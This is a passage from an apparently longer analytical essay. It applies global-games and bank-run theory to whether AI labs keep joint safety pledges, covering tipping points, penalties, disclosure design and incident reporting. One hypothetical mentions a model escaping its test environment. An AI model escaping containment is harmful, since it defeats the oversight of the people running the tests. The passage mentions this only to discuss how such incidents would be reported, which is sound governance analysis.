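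### What a lab at the margin should expect

With more than two labs, each has to guess how many of the others will keep the pledge. Suppose five labs each keep it only if their estimate of its value is above the same cutoff. A lab whose estimate is exactly at the cutoff needs to know how that estimate ranks among the five, because the labs with higher estimates will keep the pledge and those with lower estimates will abandon it.

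If the lab knew little about the pledge's value beforehand, it can't tell from its own estimate whether its error was the highest of the five, the lowest or somewhere in the middle. All five estimates contain errors of the same kind, so each rank has a probability of one fifth. The lab should therefore treat it as equally likely that 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 other labs will keep the pledge. Morris and Shin prove that with *N* players each possible number has a probability of 1/*N*, whatever the distribution of the errors. Prior knowledge complicates this, but it matters less as the private estimates become more accurate.

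Under the equal-likelihood belief, the chance that the other four labs split evenly is one in five, and the chance that they all do the same thing is two in five. If each lab decided by tossing a coin, those chances would be six in sixteen and two in sixteen. The extremes are more likely under the equal-likelihood belief because all the labs are judging the same pledge. If the lab at the margin has overestimated the pledge's value by a lot, most of the others probably have lower estimates, and they will all abandon it together.

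Morris and Shin show that a lab can replace the long chain of reasoning with a much simpler procedure and make the same choice. The lab estimates the state, assumes that every number of cooperating labs is equally likely, and does whatever is best on average. That assumption is wrong for a lab whose estimate is far from the cutoff, since it can be fairly confident about what the others will do. The lab still makes the right choice, because a pledge worth keeping under the equal-likelihood belief is even more attractive to a lab that expects most others to keep it.

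### A pledge among five labs

Suppose five equally important labs have made the same pledge. The table gives each lab's gain from keeping it rather than abandoning it.

| Other labs that keep the pledge | Gain from keeping it | With a penalty of 1.5 for abandoning | With the lone keeper's loss cut to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +6 | +7.5 | +6 |
| 3 | +3 | +4.5 | +3 |
| 2 | 0 | +1.5 | 0 |
| 1 | −4 | −2.5 | −4 |
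| 0 | −10 | −8.5 | −4 |
| **Average** | **−1** | **+0.5** | **+0.2** |

"All keep" and "all abandon" are both equilibria of the original game. "All keep" holds by a comfortable margin, since a lab that abandoned the pledge alone would give up 6. But the average of the five gains is −1, so the pledge fails once the labs see the payoffs with small private errors. A lab at the margin has to account for the possibility that it will be the only one keeping the pledge, which would mean a loss of 10.

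A penalty of 1.5 for abandoning the pledge raises every gain by 1.5 and the average to +0.5, so the pledge holds. Any penalty above 1 would be enough. Even without a penalty, cutting the lone keeper's loss from 10 to 4, perhaps with an outside guarantee, raises the average to +0.2, so the pledge also holds. Any loss below 5 would be enough.

Neither remedy removes the bad equilibrium if every lab knows the payoffs exactly. With the penalty in place, a lab that expects to keep the pledge alone would still lose 8.5 by keeping it. The penalty works by changing what a lab at the margin does, which changes what labs with slightly lower estimates expect, and so on through successively lower estimates. If the remedy works, all five labs keep the pledge, so no lab pays the penalty and the guarantor never has to compensate a lone keeper.

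### A formula for many labs

With many labs, the same reasoning gives a formula for the tipping point, the lowest strength (θ) at which a pledge holds. A lab that abandons the pledge loses *c* whether or not the pledge survives, through a damaged reputation, angry staff or lost contracts. A lab still keeping its commitment when the pledge collapses loses *b*, for example because rivals have already taken its customers. Abandoning the pledge avoids this second loss, so the benefit is *b* if the pledge collapses and zero if it survives.

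A lab at the margin treats every share of departing labs, from none to all, as equally likely. The pledge collapses if that share reaches θ, which has a probability of 1 − θ. If θ is 0.7, for instance, only shares from 0.7 to 1 bring the pledge down, and their combined probability is 0.3. At the tipping point θ*, the expected gain from abandoning equals its cost:

(1 − θ*) × *b* = *c*, which gives θ* = 1 − *c*/*b*.

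Pledges weaker than θ* collapse and stronger ones hold, so a low tipping point is good news. The formula is a simple case of the condition that Morris and Shin give for currency attacks, in which the cost of selling the currency takes the place of *c* and the profit from a devaluation takes the place of *b*. With *b* set at 1, it gives the following results:

| Cost of abandoning (*c*) | Tipping point (θ*) | Pledge with θ = 0.3 | Pledge with θ = 0.5 | Pledge with θ = 0.8 |
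|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | Collapses | Collapses | Holds |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | Collapses | Holds | Holds |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | Holds | Holds | Holds |

When *c* is 0.3, even a pledge that fails only if 65 per cent of the labs leave will collapse. A pledge on speed, with θ close to 0, will hold only if a lab would lose nearly as much by abandoning it as by still keeping it when it collapses.

Near the tipping point, a small increase in a pledge's strength has a large effect. If θ* is 0.7 and the designers raise the pledge's strength from 0.65 to 0.75, almost nobody leaves a pledge that would otherwise have collapsed. Morris and Shin make the same point about a central bank that adds to its reserves. When private errors are very small, the extra reserves work entirely by deterring speculators, so the bank doesn't need to spend them on defense.

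Reducing what each participant stands to lose if a pledge fails can make it more likely to fail. Morris and Shin show this with lenders who can either renew a loan to a project or take back collateral. Better collateral protects a lender if the project fails, but it also makes lenders more willing to withdraw, so the project fails more often. In one of their examples, raising the collateral from nothing to a tenth of the loan's face value increases the chance of failure from 50 to 84 per cent and reduces the value of the loan from 0.50 to 0.24. A lab with a finished model ready to release the day it leaves a pledge is protected in a similar way. For that lab *c* is low, and if its rivals are in the same position, the tipping point is high.

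### What panic means when the tipping point is unique

We have assumed so far that each departure makes the next more attractive. In a bank run, this is true only until withdrawals have used up the bank's money. After that, a depositor who doesn't try to withdraw gets nothing, however many others do. Each extra person in the queue also lowers a depositor's chance of being paid by joining it, so the gain from trying to withdraw falls.

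Goldstein and Pauzner (2005), in *Demand-Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs*, proved that a bank still has a single tipping point under a weaker condition. As more people withdraw, the advantage of waiting must shrink steadily until it is gone, and must not come back. The private errors must also be spread evenly over a fixed range. Safety pledges may well resemble bank runs in this way, because once every lab is rushing out new models, one more hurried release probably wins fewer customers than it would have while the others were still holding back.

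Goldstein and Pauzner also showed that a bank becomes more vulnerable to runs when it promises more to people who withdraw early. Diamond's hundred-depositor bank, for example, pays 1.28 for early withdrawal. A depositor who treats every share of withdrawals from 25 to 100 per cent as equally likely can expect about 1.24 from withdrawing and 0.89 from waiting. If depositors care only about the average amount of money they receive, they run, although nothing is wrong with the bank's projects. If the bank had promised 1.16 instead, depositors could expect about 1.14 from withdrawing and 1.17 from waiting, so they would wait. Goldstein and Pauzner conclude that banks should offer depositors less insurance against an early need for cash than they would if runs were impossible, but usually still some.

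When a model has a unique tipping point, a run can be a panic even though the economy's condition determines whether it happens. In Goldstein and Pauzner's model, most runs are panics in this sense, because depositors withdraw only out of fear that others will. Bad economic news matters mainly because each depositor can infer from it what the others are likely to be thinking. The view that bank runs follow bad economic news is therefore compatible with the view that they result from failures of coordination.

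The same would be true of a pledge. After a collapse, each lab could honestly say that it left only because it expected the others to leave, yet an outsider who knew θ, *c* and *b* could have predicted the collapse. It may be more useful to ask how close a broken pledge was to its tipping point beforehand than to look for the event that set off the collapse, such as a rival's surprise release, as investigators tend to do. The same event would have done little to a stronger pledge.

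### Laboratory tests

Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2001), in *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture*, tested the theory on 345 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona, in 25 sessions of 15 people. The students chose repeatedly between two options. Option A paid a fixed amount, either 20 or 50 points. Option B paid an amount *Y*, between 10 and 90 points, if enough people chose it, and otherwise paid nothing. The higher *Y* was, the fewer people had to choose B for it to pay. In some sessions everyone saw *Y*, while in the others each student saw a private estimate of *Y* that could be off by up to 10 points.

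The researchers modeled B on a speculative attack on a currency but gave the students neutral labels. For pledges, B corresponds to keeping the pledge, because its payoff is high only if enough others choose it too, and A corresponds to abandoning it. A lower threshold then means people are more willing to rely on one another.

Each session had 16 rounds of ten choices, with feedback after every round. When *Y* was 40, B needed six people to succeed in the easier version and ten in the harder one. About 92 per cent of the time, first-time participants chose A when *Y* was below some personal threshold and B when it was above, as the theory requires. The next table compares the predicted thresholds with the values of *Y* at which B began to succeed.

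| Safe payoff | Version | Predicted with private numbers | Observed with private numbers | Observed when all saw *Y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Easier | 32.4 | 29.4 | 26.6 |
| 20 | Harder | 41.8 | 44.2 | 40.5 |
| 50 | Easier | 61.0 | 52.8 | 51.6 |
| 50 | Harder | 66.0 | 54.7 | 52.8 |

The theory correctly predicts the direction of every change but is less accurate about the size. A better safe option raised the threshold in both versions, and so did a harder hurdle at both safe payoffs. In the harder version, raising the safe payoff from 20 to 50 should have raised the threshold by 24 points with private numbers, but it rose by less than 11. Making the hurdle harder had a larger effect than predicted when the safe payoff was 20 and a smaller one when it was 50.

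In three of the four cases with private numbers, the students cooperated at lower values of *Y* than the theory predicts, and at much lower values when the safe payoff was 50. If labs behaved similarly, some pledges that fail the averaging test would hold. Showing everyone the true *Y* lowered the threshold by about another 2.5 points. *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2004), the published version of the study, describes this as a pull towards the equilibrium that pays everyone most.

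Earlier experience also affected thresholds. Groups that had first played with a safe payoff of 50 later had thresholds about 5 points lower at a safe payoff of 20 than groups that started at 20. Heinemann and colleagues had expected the opposite. One explanation they offer is that B needed fewer people at 50 points, so the students saw coordination succeed early and trusted the group more afterwards. Keeping easy pledges might similarly help labs keep a harder one, though an experiment with students choosing between two buttons is weak evidence about labs. Labs may also get only one or two chances to learn, compared with the students' 160.

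Helland, Iachan and colleagues ran a similar game in *Information quality and regime change*, with 160 people in 16 groups of ten, using the harder version with a safe payoff of 20. The private numbers could be wrong by up to 10 points in half of the groups and by up to 20 in the other half. Theory predicts that less accurate information makes people slightly bolder in this game, lowering the threshold from 41.4 to 37.8. In the first round, the average threshold was 37.1 with the small errors and 42.8 with the large ones, so less accurate information apparently made people more cautious. With only eight groups per condition, the evidence for this reversal is modest (*p* = 0.08), but the results were clearly inconsistent with the predicted difference.

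Helland and colleagues suggest that most people reason only one or two steps ahead. Their best-fitting model puts 78 per cent of participants in that group, but it also treats most individual choices as noisy, so the exact figure deserves little weight. Szkup and Trevino (2015), in *Costly information acquisition in a speculative attack*, also found a result the theory had not predicted. They let people pay for more accurate private information, and as it improved, behaviour moved away from risk dominance and towards the outcome that was best for everyone.

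### How much depends on the assumed information

Weinstein and Yildiz (2007) raise the most serious theoretical objection in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*. They agree that small doubts can leave only one possible outcome, but show that a different set of small doubts can leave a different outcome.

One of their examples, adapted from the economist Ariel Rubinstein, uses the same two-player game with *v* equal to 0.4. This is below 0.5, so by the rule above both labs should abandon the pledge. Suppose one lab learns the value and its computer automatically sends a message to the other lab. The other lab's computer sends back a confirmation, and the two computers keep confirming each message they receive. Each message has an even chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops at the first loss. After many messages, both labs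 know that *v* is 0.4, each knows that the other knows, and so on for many levels, but only finitely many.

Even if the labs have exchanged a thousand messages confirming that *v* is 0.4, what they do depends on what other value *v* could have had at the start. A lab waiting for a reply thinks there is a two-thirds chance that its last message got lost, which would leave the other lab one step behind. If the alternative value was −0.4, the lab at the first step abandons the pledge. The lab at the next step expects this with a probability of two thirds, so keeping the pledge is worth at most 0.4 − 0.67 = −0.27 to it. It abandons too, as does the lab at every later step. If the alternative was 1.2, the lab at the first step keeps the pledge. The lab at the next step then expects abandonment with a probability of at most one third, so keeping the pledge is worth at least 0.4 − 0.33 = 0.07 to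 it, and the labs keep the pledge at every step.

Weinstein and Yildiz prove that this is general. If a game has several outcomes that rational players could reach, a suitable small change in beliefs can make any of them the only one. So an analyst who knows only a limited number of levels of the players' beliefs about each other can't rule out any of these outcomes. Whether a pledge holds depends largely on which remote possibility the labs have in mind. It unravels if each lab half suspects that another has secretly decided the pledge is worthless, but it may hold if they suspect that one of them would keep it no matter what.

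Penta (2013) replies that the proof lets players doubt everything about one another's payoffs, a more demanding test than many situations call for. Labs can reasonably take some things for granted, such as the published terms of an accord. Weinstein and Yildiz also note that Kajii and Morris reached a different conclusion by allowing only doubts that were improbable from the start. In the two-player game, doubts of that kind can select the risk-dominant outcome but not the other. The message example doesn't meet this condition, because the alternative value had a probability of one half before the first message.

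Morris and Shin (2007), in *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, list a related criticism, that nobody knows what the private signals are in real life. For labs they might be recruiters' gossip, chip orders or the mood at a conference. But the equal-likelihood belief does not depend on players receiving the true value plus an error. *Coordination and Continuous Stochastic Choice* derives the same belief for players who choose what information to gather, as long as they can't perfectly tell apart two almost identical situations. That seems a safe assumption about labs judging a pledge. Strong public information is a bigger threat to the result, because it can shift the tipping point or bring back both equilibria.

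### Ranking designs without exact numbers

Labs are also few and unequal. Their small number alone has little effect on the calculation, since the equal-likelihood belief holds exactly for five labs or six, but the assessor must be careful about what *b* means. Suppose a pledge among six labs collapses when a third lab leaves. If *b* is a loss that a lab avoids by leaving, three of its five rivals must leave before it suffers that loss by staying. The chance of this is one half, so the pledge holds if *c* is more than half of *b*. If *b* is a prize that a lab wins by leaving a pledge that then collapses, its own departure counts towards the three, so only two rivals need to leave. The chance of this is two thirds, so the pledge holds if *c* is more than two thirds of *b*.

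Inequality between labs is harder to deal with, because counting departures makes little sense when one lab matters more than three others. Labs can also weaken a pledge gradually instead of simply keeping or abandoning it. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner show in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* that small errors in what players observe still lead to a single outcome with any number of players and choices. However, that outcome may depend on fine details of the errors that no assessor could observe.

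Nobody can measure *c* and *b* precisely either, but a range may be enough for some pledges. If the cost of abandoning is between 30 and 60 per cent of the loss from being caught by a collapse, the tipping point is between 0.4 and 0.7. A pledge with a strength of 0.2 then fails and one with a strength of 0.8 holds, wherever the tipping point lies in that range. The range is too wide to tell whether a pledge with a strength of 0.5 holds.

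Comparing two designs for the same pledge requires less information than predicting whether either will hold. In the five-lab example, each row of the table has the same weight, so adding 5 points to any row adds 1 to the average, whatever the original payoffs were. An assessor who knows roughly what each change is worth to a lab can therefore rank the changes without knowing the rest of the table.

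The ranking depends on the equal weights, which Weinstein and Yildiz question. The next table shows how much three changes would add to a lab's expected gain from keeping the pledge, given different beliefs about what the other labs will do. In the last column, the lab thinks there is a 35 per cent chance that none of the others will keep it and a 5 per cent chance that they all will.

| Change | Every number of keepers equally likely | Each other lab tosses a coin | Low trust |
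|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 1.5 for abandoning | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Lone keeper's loss cut from 10 to 4 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 2.1 |
| Gain when all keep raised from 6 to 12 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The penalty helps equally whatever the labs believe about one another, so it is the safest choice for a designer who doesn't know what they believe. Protecting the lone keeper helps most when trust is low. Raising the reward for full success helps just as much under the equal-likelihood belief, but a lab that doubts its rivals gives little weight to a reward it doesn't expect to receive. A designer who must choose between protection and a larger reward should protect the lone keeper, unless the labs already trust each other, in which case the pledge probably needs neither.

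The experiments support rankings of this kind better than the exact thresholds. Behaviour moved in the predicted direction every time Heinemann and colleagues changed the payoffs or the number of people needed, but it moved in the opposite direction to the prediction when Helland and colleagues changed the accuracy of private information. An assessor can therefore put some trust in the theory's predictions about whether a penalty or a guarantee will help a pledge, but much less in its predictions about whether better-informed labs will be more likely to keep it.

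## Deciding what information to make public

The formula θ* = 1 − *c*/*b* assumes that labs judge a pledge mostly on private evidence. But much of what they know is public, and whoever runs a pledge can choose how much to publish. From a public report, each lab learns about the pledge and also learns what evidence the other labs have just received. A lab that hears a private rumour that a pledge is weak may stay, since its rivals may have heard nothing. If it reads the same news in a report sent to every lab, it has to worry that the others are preparing to leave.

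### When a report leaves only one tipping point

Suppose a report estimates the strength of a pledge at *y*, with an error whose standard deviation is σy. Each lab also has a private estimate, with an error of standard deviation σx. Angeletos and Werning (2006), in *Crises and Prices*, set out the standard version of this model, which comes from Morris and Shin and describes attacks on currencies and banks. Applied to a pledge among many labs, it gives this equation for the tipping point:

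Φ⁻¹(θ*) − (σx/σy²)θ* = √(1 + σx²/σy²) × Φ⁻¹(1 − *c*/*b*) − (σx/σy²)*y*

Φ(*t*) is the chance that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below *t*, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.2) is about −0.84. As before, *c* is what a lab loses by abandoning the pledge, and *b* is what it loses if it is still keeping the pledge when the pledge collapses.

The equation combines two conditions. First, each lab abandons the pledge if its private estimate is below some cutoff, and at the tipping point the share of labs below the cutoff must equal θ*. Second, a lab whose estimate is at the cutoff must be indifferent between keeping and abandoning the pledge, so it puts the chance of collapse at *c*/*b* after taking the report into account. As the errors in the private estimates shrink towards zero, labs stop using the report and the equation reduces to θ* = 1 − *c*/*b*.

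The equation has a single solution for every possible reading *y* only if

σx ≤ σy²√(2π), where √(2π) is about 2.51.

Private estimates differ from lab to lab, so a lab that relies on its own can't easily predict what the others will do. This uncertainty removes the extra equilibria. When the report is accurate compared with the private estimates, all the labs rely on it and can predict one another much better, so either set of expectations can be self-fulfilling.

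The next table takes *c*/*b* = 0.5 and σx = 0.15. The equation then shortens to Φ⁻¹(θ*) = (σx/σy²)(θ* − *y*).

| Reading in the report (*y*) | Tipping point if σy = 0.3 | Tipping point if σy = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | About 0.2 | Below 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | About 0.04, 0.5 or 0.96 |
| 0.3 | About 0.8 | Above 0.99 |

With the less accurate report, σx is below the limit of 0.226, so there is always one tipping point, but it still moves a long way depending on the reported strength. A pledge with a true strength of 0.4 holds if the report happens to put its strength at 0.7 and collapses if the report puts it at 0.5.

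When the report's reading drops from 0.7 to 0.3, a lab's cutoff rises in equilibrium from 0.08 to 0.92, mainly because each lab expects the others to become more nervous and knows that they expect the same of it. Very little of the rise comes from what a lab learns from the report about the pledge. The lab's private estimate is twice as accurate as the report, so it gives the report only a fifth of the weight, and the drop lowers its own estimate of the pledge's strength by 0.08. That alone would raise its cutoff by 0.1.

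The more accurate report violates the condition because the limit falls to 0.1. After a reading of 0.5, there are three solutions for the tipping point. If labs expect one another to keep the pledge, the tipping point is about 0.04 and almost any pledge holds. If they expect one another to abandon it, the tipping point is about 0.96 and almost any pledge collapses. The third solution, 0.5, is unstable because a small change in expectations would push the labs towards one of the other two. The more accurate report therefore makes the outcome harder to predict, even though it is more informative about the pledge.

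Greater accuracy causes this problem only for intermediate readings, between about 0.42 and 0.58 in the example. Outside that range, greater accuracy makes good readings more reassuring and bad readings more damaging. A modest penalty can also remove the problem. If the loss from abandoning rises from 0.5 to 0.6 of *b*, a reading of 0.5 leaves only one tipping point, at about 0.02.

Reports can cross the limit even while private information is improving. Hellwig (2002), in *Public information, private information, and the multiplicity of equilibria in coordination games*, worked out how fast public errors must shrink for multiple equilibria to return. In the example, if labs' private estimates become four times as accurate, a report only has to become twice as accurate to reach the limit again. Angeletos and Werning add that some public information improves as a result of private information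 improving. A market price reflects what traders know, so it becomes more accurate when their information does, and in their main model small private errors guarantee multiple equilibria. They find the same when everyone sees a noisy public measure of what others are doing, which matters for any scheme that lets labs observe one another's compliance.

Deep disagreement may protect against this. *A Global Game with Heterogenous Priors* (2013) finds that players who start from different enough beliefs reach a single equilibrium whatever public signals they receive. Labs disagree widely about the dangers of AI, but nobody has measured whether they disagree enough about one another's pledges for this result to apply.

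### Common knowledge and how close to it labs need to get

A perfectly accurate report that every lab reads would make the pledge's strength common knowledge: everyone would know it, everyone would know that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In practice, labs never quite reach common knowledge. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) showed that even a large but finite number of levels of this knowledge can leave players behaving as if they had hardly communicated. Weinstein and Yildiz's example of computers exchanging confirmations is a variant of that game. *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (Morris and Shin, 1996) explains why that exchange fails and how a simpler one succeeds.

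Their example of two generals planning an attack also works with two labs. Lab A learns from its own tests that a pledge is worth keeping if lab B keeps it too. As in the stag hunt, each lab gains 1 if both keep the pledge and loses 3 if it keeps the pledge alone, so it needs to be at least 75 per cent confident that the other will keep it. A sends B this result in a message that has a 1 per cent chance of being lost. If B hears nothing, it abandons the pledge because it assumes that A found nothing.

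If the labs' computers then confirm every message they receive, the pledge unravels as in Weinstein and Yildiz's example, even though few messages get lost. This happens because a lab still waiting for a reply thinks its last message is slightly more likely to have been lost than received.

If A sends the news once and the computers send no confirmations, A is 99 per cent sure that B received it. That is well above the 75 per cent it needs, so A keeps the pledge, and so does B if the message arrived. The labs do better with less communication because neither is expecting a reply that would alarm it by not arriving.

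*Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) distinguishes the two cases using the concept of common *p*-belief. A fact is common *p*-belief if everyone thinks it at least *p* likely, everyone thinks it at least *p* likely that everyone does, and so on. The news is common 99 per cent belief after the single message arrives, but with endless confirmations it never becomes even common 50 per cent belief. If a lab that keeps its commitment alone loses *M* times what it would gain from joint success, the labs need common belief of at least *M*/(*M* + 1), which is 75 per cent when *M* is 3 and 91 per cent when *M* is 10. Protecting labs from that loss therefore also lowers the level of common belief that a public announcement has to create.

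When a pledge has several members, information should reach all of them at once. *Faulty Communication* (Morris 2000) found that coordination failure can persist among more than two players who hold public meetings but never all meet together. Private calls between chief executives, or a chain of small meetings, may therefore leave every lab well informed but still unsure of the others. Morris and Shin describe a similar problem with a message that is certain to arrive but may take a moment longer than expected. If the generals have no shared clock and the loss from acting alone is large enough, neither ever acts, because each waits for the other to move first. Labs could fix a publication date in advance, which would serve as a shared clock.

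Even a very strong common belief doesn't support every kind of promise. Morris and Shin consider players who choose from a continuous range and want to match one another. Suppose two labs each choose a speed of development, want to slow down together when danger is high, and have 99 per cent accurate information about the danger. If a lab gains nothing from adjusting its speed except a closer match with its rival, it changes its choice slightly to allow for the 1 per cent chance that the rival has different information. The rival allows for that change, and the adjustments continue until both labs ignore the danger and always go at the same speed. Labs have other reasons to react to danger, so they wouldn't ignore it in practice, but the result is a reason to prefer pledges with a few distinct levels over a speed limit that changes with every new measurement.

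### The employees' statement

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms".

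The theory supports Schulman's reasoning. Researchers at rival labs talk to one another, and many must already have known that others were worried. Unlike private conversations, a public list of signatories and their employers let each lab see who had signed elsewhere and be sure that its rivals saw the same list. After that, a lab that proposed joint restraint ran less risk of seeming to be the only one that had lost its nerve.

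The statement made a shared worry common knowledge, but a lab deciding whether to keep a pledge needs to know what its rivals will do. The signatories spoke for themselves, and no company promised anything. The statement also describes intense competitive pressure on each company not to slow down alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented more bluntly that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". A lab that reads this learns that its rivals see the danger but will probably keep going unless everyone stops. That is useful for starting negotiations on a joint pledge, but it would not reassure a lab thinking of slowing down first. The chief executives' calls for pacing came two months later.

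### Full disclosure, grades or silence

Bank supervisors have faced the same choice when deciding how much of a stress test's results to publish. A stress test estimates whether a bank could survive a severe shock. During the financial crisis, US regulators announced the procedures for a stress test on 10 February 2009 and published the results on 7 May. *Panics and Early Warnings* (Basak and Zhou, 2025) cites several studies that judged the test effective.

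A made-up example shows why publishing only a pass or fail grade can work better than publishing nothing or everything. A trusted grader examines 100 pledges. Twenty are doomed and will collapse whatever the labs do. Fifteen are fragile, meaning they hold if labs keep them but collapse if labs expect them to. The other 65 are secure and hold however many labs leave. A lab again gains 1 by keeping a pledge that holds and loses 3 by keeping one that collapses, so it must be at least 75 per cent confident that a pledge will hold to keep it. The grader plans for the worst case, in which labs abandon a pledge whenever that would be a reasonable response to fear.

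| What the grader publishes | How likely a fragile pledge looks to be secure | What happens to the 15 fragile pledges in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% | They collapse |
| The exact category | 0% | They collapse |
| "Fail" for doomed pledges and "pass" for the rest | 81% | They hold |

If nothing is published, the risk that a pledge is doomed drives labs away from all of them. With full disclosure, labs keep the secure pledges but can also see which ones are fragile, and those can unravel. A pass grade that covers both secure and fragile pledges protects both. Of the 80 pledges that pass, 65 are secure, so a lab that sees a pass should keep the pledge even if it expects every other lab to leave.

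A lenient test isn't always enough. If 40 pledges are secure and 40 are fragile, passing all 80 leaves labs only 50 per cent confident that any one pledge is secure, and the fragile ones collapse. If the grader instead fails 27 of the fragile pledges, the other 13 survive, because 40 of the 53 pledges that pass are secure. *Bayesian Persuasion in Coordination Games* (Goldstein and Huang, 2016) has a similar result. A policymaker commits in advance to abandon a regime if its condition is below a set threshold, so people who see the regime continue think it is stronger and are less likely to attack it. The organisers of a pledge could similarly promise to dissolve it if an auditor finds it too weak. They would have to mean it, because the pledge's survival is reassuring only if they would have dissolved a weak one.

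The labs in this example know only what the grader tells them. Inostroza and Pavan (2025), in *Adversarial coordination and public information design*, also allow for private information and find that the best policy makes everyone sure what others will do but not why. After a pass, some labs keep the pledge because their private evidence already convinces them that it is secure. Less confident labs keep it because they count on the first group, and still less confident ones count on both. If the grader revealed exactly how secure the pledge was, and the answer was middling, no lab would be convinced by its private evidence, and the less confident labs would have nobody to count on. Inostroza and Pavan conclude that a stress test should make the market's response clear without creating agreement about how sound the bank is.

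In Inostroza and Pavan's model, a bare pass or fail is the best policy if announcements can't change which players are more optimistic than others. Otherwise, adding detail can sometimes save more banks. In one example, announcing a pass along with whether the bank's condition is extreme or intermediate prevents every avoidable failure, which a pass or fail alone can't do. In other cases, the best test passes some weaker banks and fails some stronger ones, because this makes it harder for everyone to work out a bank's true condition. A grader of safety pledges would find it hard to defend such a policy in public.

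The timing of a grade can matter more than its detail. Basak and Zhou study players who can leave at once or wait, and propose a "disaster alert". In a version of their two-player example with labs, a lab gets 1 if it leaves a pledge immediately, 2 if it stays to the end and the pledge holds, 0 if it stays to the end and the pledge collapses, and slightly less than 1, say 0.9, if it leaves a collapsing pledge late. Suppose the pledge has a 10 per cent chance of collapsing whatever the labs do, a 70 per cent chance of holding only if both labs stay, and a 20 per cent chance of holding regardless.

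If lab A expects lab B to leave at once, keeping the pledge to the end is worth only 0.4 to A (20 per cent of 2), so A leaves too. An early announcement that the pledge is not doomed raises this only to 0.44. Now suppose the organisers promise to warn both labs, just before the last chance to leave, if the pledge can no longer succeed, either because it was doomed or because a lab has left. Even if B is sure to leave, waiting and obeying the warning is worth at least 1.12 to A (a 20 per cent chance of 2 and an 80 per cent chance of 0.9). Both labs therefore wait, and unless the pledge was doomed from the start, no warning comes and both keep it.

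The alert works in this example as long as the loss from leaving late is less than 0.25. Depositors who wait a day may well lose less than that. But a lab that has held back a finished model for six months may already have lost its customers, so whoever issues alerts to labs would need to learn of any departure and announce it quickly.

### When defending a pledge reveals weakness

Besides publishing a grade, organisers who fear a collapse can call an emergency meeting, offer to compensate labs that stay, or announce new penalties. Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan (2006), in *Signaling in a Global Game*, explain how such a defence can go wrong. In their model, a central bank can pay to make attacks on its currency peg more costly. A very weak bank won't do so because the peg isn't worth the expense, and a very strong one doesn't need to. A bank that defends the peg therefore reveals that it is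 moderately strong, and at that strength the outcome depends on what speculators expect one another to do.

Suppose a lab loses half as much by abandoning a pledge as it would in a collapse, the errors in labs' private estimates of the pledge's strength have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the organisers value the pledge at its strength minus the share of labs that leave. Without any defence, the pledge collapses if its strength is below 0.5. Now suppose a credible defence costs the organisers 0.3. If labs treat it as proof of resolve, the organisers defend pledges with a strength between 0.3 and about 0.4, and only pledges weaker than 0.3 collapse. In another equilibrium, labs ignore the defence, so the organisers have no reason to mount one and every pledge below 0.5 collapses. Angeletos and colleagues call this a policy trap, because the best policy depends on what the labs expect.

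An earlier version, *Coordination and Policy Traps*, makes predictions that hold in all these equilibria. Stronger regimes are less likely to fall, and policymakers pay to defend a regime only if its strength is within a small, moderate range, which narrows as private information improves. *The Signaling Role of Leaders in Global Games* (2022) shows that signalling leaves only one equilibrium if the leader is unsure of the true state and the errors are large enough.

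If organisers choose their defence after learning how weak the pledge is, their choice can reveal that weakness to the labs. An audit held every March avoids this problem because its timing is fixed in advance, while one called at a week's notice may trigger the withdrawals it was meant to prevent. For the same reason, it is better to write compensation and penalties into the original text than to offer them in a crisis. Chief executives should probably also limit unprompted statements that their commitment is as strong as ever, since readers will wonder why they are making them.

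Withholding an assessment can reveal weakness in the same way. If organisers publish assessments only when they are favourable, labs will soon learn to treat a missing one as bad news. The grader in the stress-test models therefore commits to a disclosure rule before seeing the results.

### Risk reports, incident reports and capability evaluations

None of these papers is about AI, and their lessons don't apply to every document a lab might publish. The bank models concern news about whether a bank will survive, and bad news gives depositors a reason to run. News about AI is often about how dangerous the technology is, which can have the opposite effect, because evidence that racing is dangerous gives labs a reason to keep a pledge. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, for instance, a higher hazard favours pacing.

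A risk report, in which a lab assesses whether its models could cause severe harm and whether its safeguards are adequate, should therefore set out the evidence of danger in full. Publishing that evidence does more good than circulating it privately, because a pledge may fail if one leading lab thinks the danger is small, and the other labs need to know whether that lab has seen the evidence. Forecasts about the pledge itself can do harm, though. Saying that the lab's commitment is "under review" because of competition sends a middling public signal about the pledge's strength, the type that did most harm in the numerical example. A lab could instead state whether it has met the pledge's conditions for the period and explain how it reached that judgement.

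If a model escapes its test environment despite careful precautions, the incident report is mainly evidence of danger and may strengthen the pledge. If it escapes because the lab skipped a test it had promised to run, the other labs also learn that the lab broke its word. Early coverage often won't distinguish between these explanations, so rivals may react to the wrong one. A sensible rule would be for the lab to report the harm immediately, give a date for a finding on the cause, and have an outside body release that finding to all the labs and the public at the same time. Routinely reporting small incidents would also help, because if a lab reports only disasters, people will see every report as a sign of a crisis.

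The dilemma is hardest for capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do. Detailed scores show which lab is ahead and by how much, and in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, knowing this can increase the danger. But Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain, because a lab can't match a rival whose position it doesn't know. Publishing whether each model is above or below agreed danger levels is a reasonable compromise. Labs would learn which safeguards a rival's model requires but less about the exact gap, and they would have a few clear levels to coordinate on. This works less well if a lab suspects that a rival is just below a level and about to jump well past it, so the evaluations would have to be frequent.

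### Openness for other reasons

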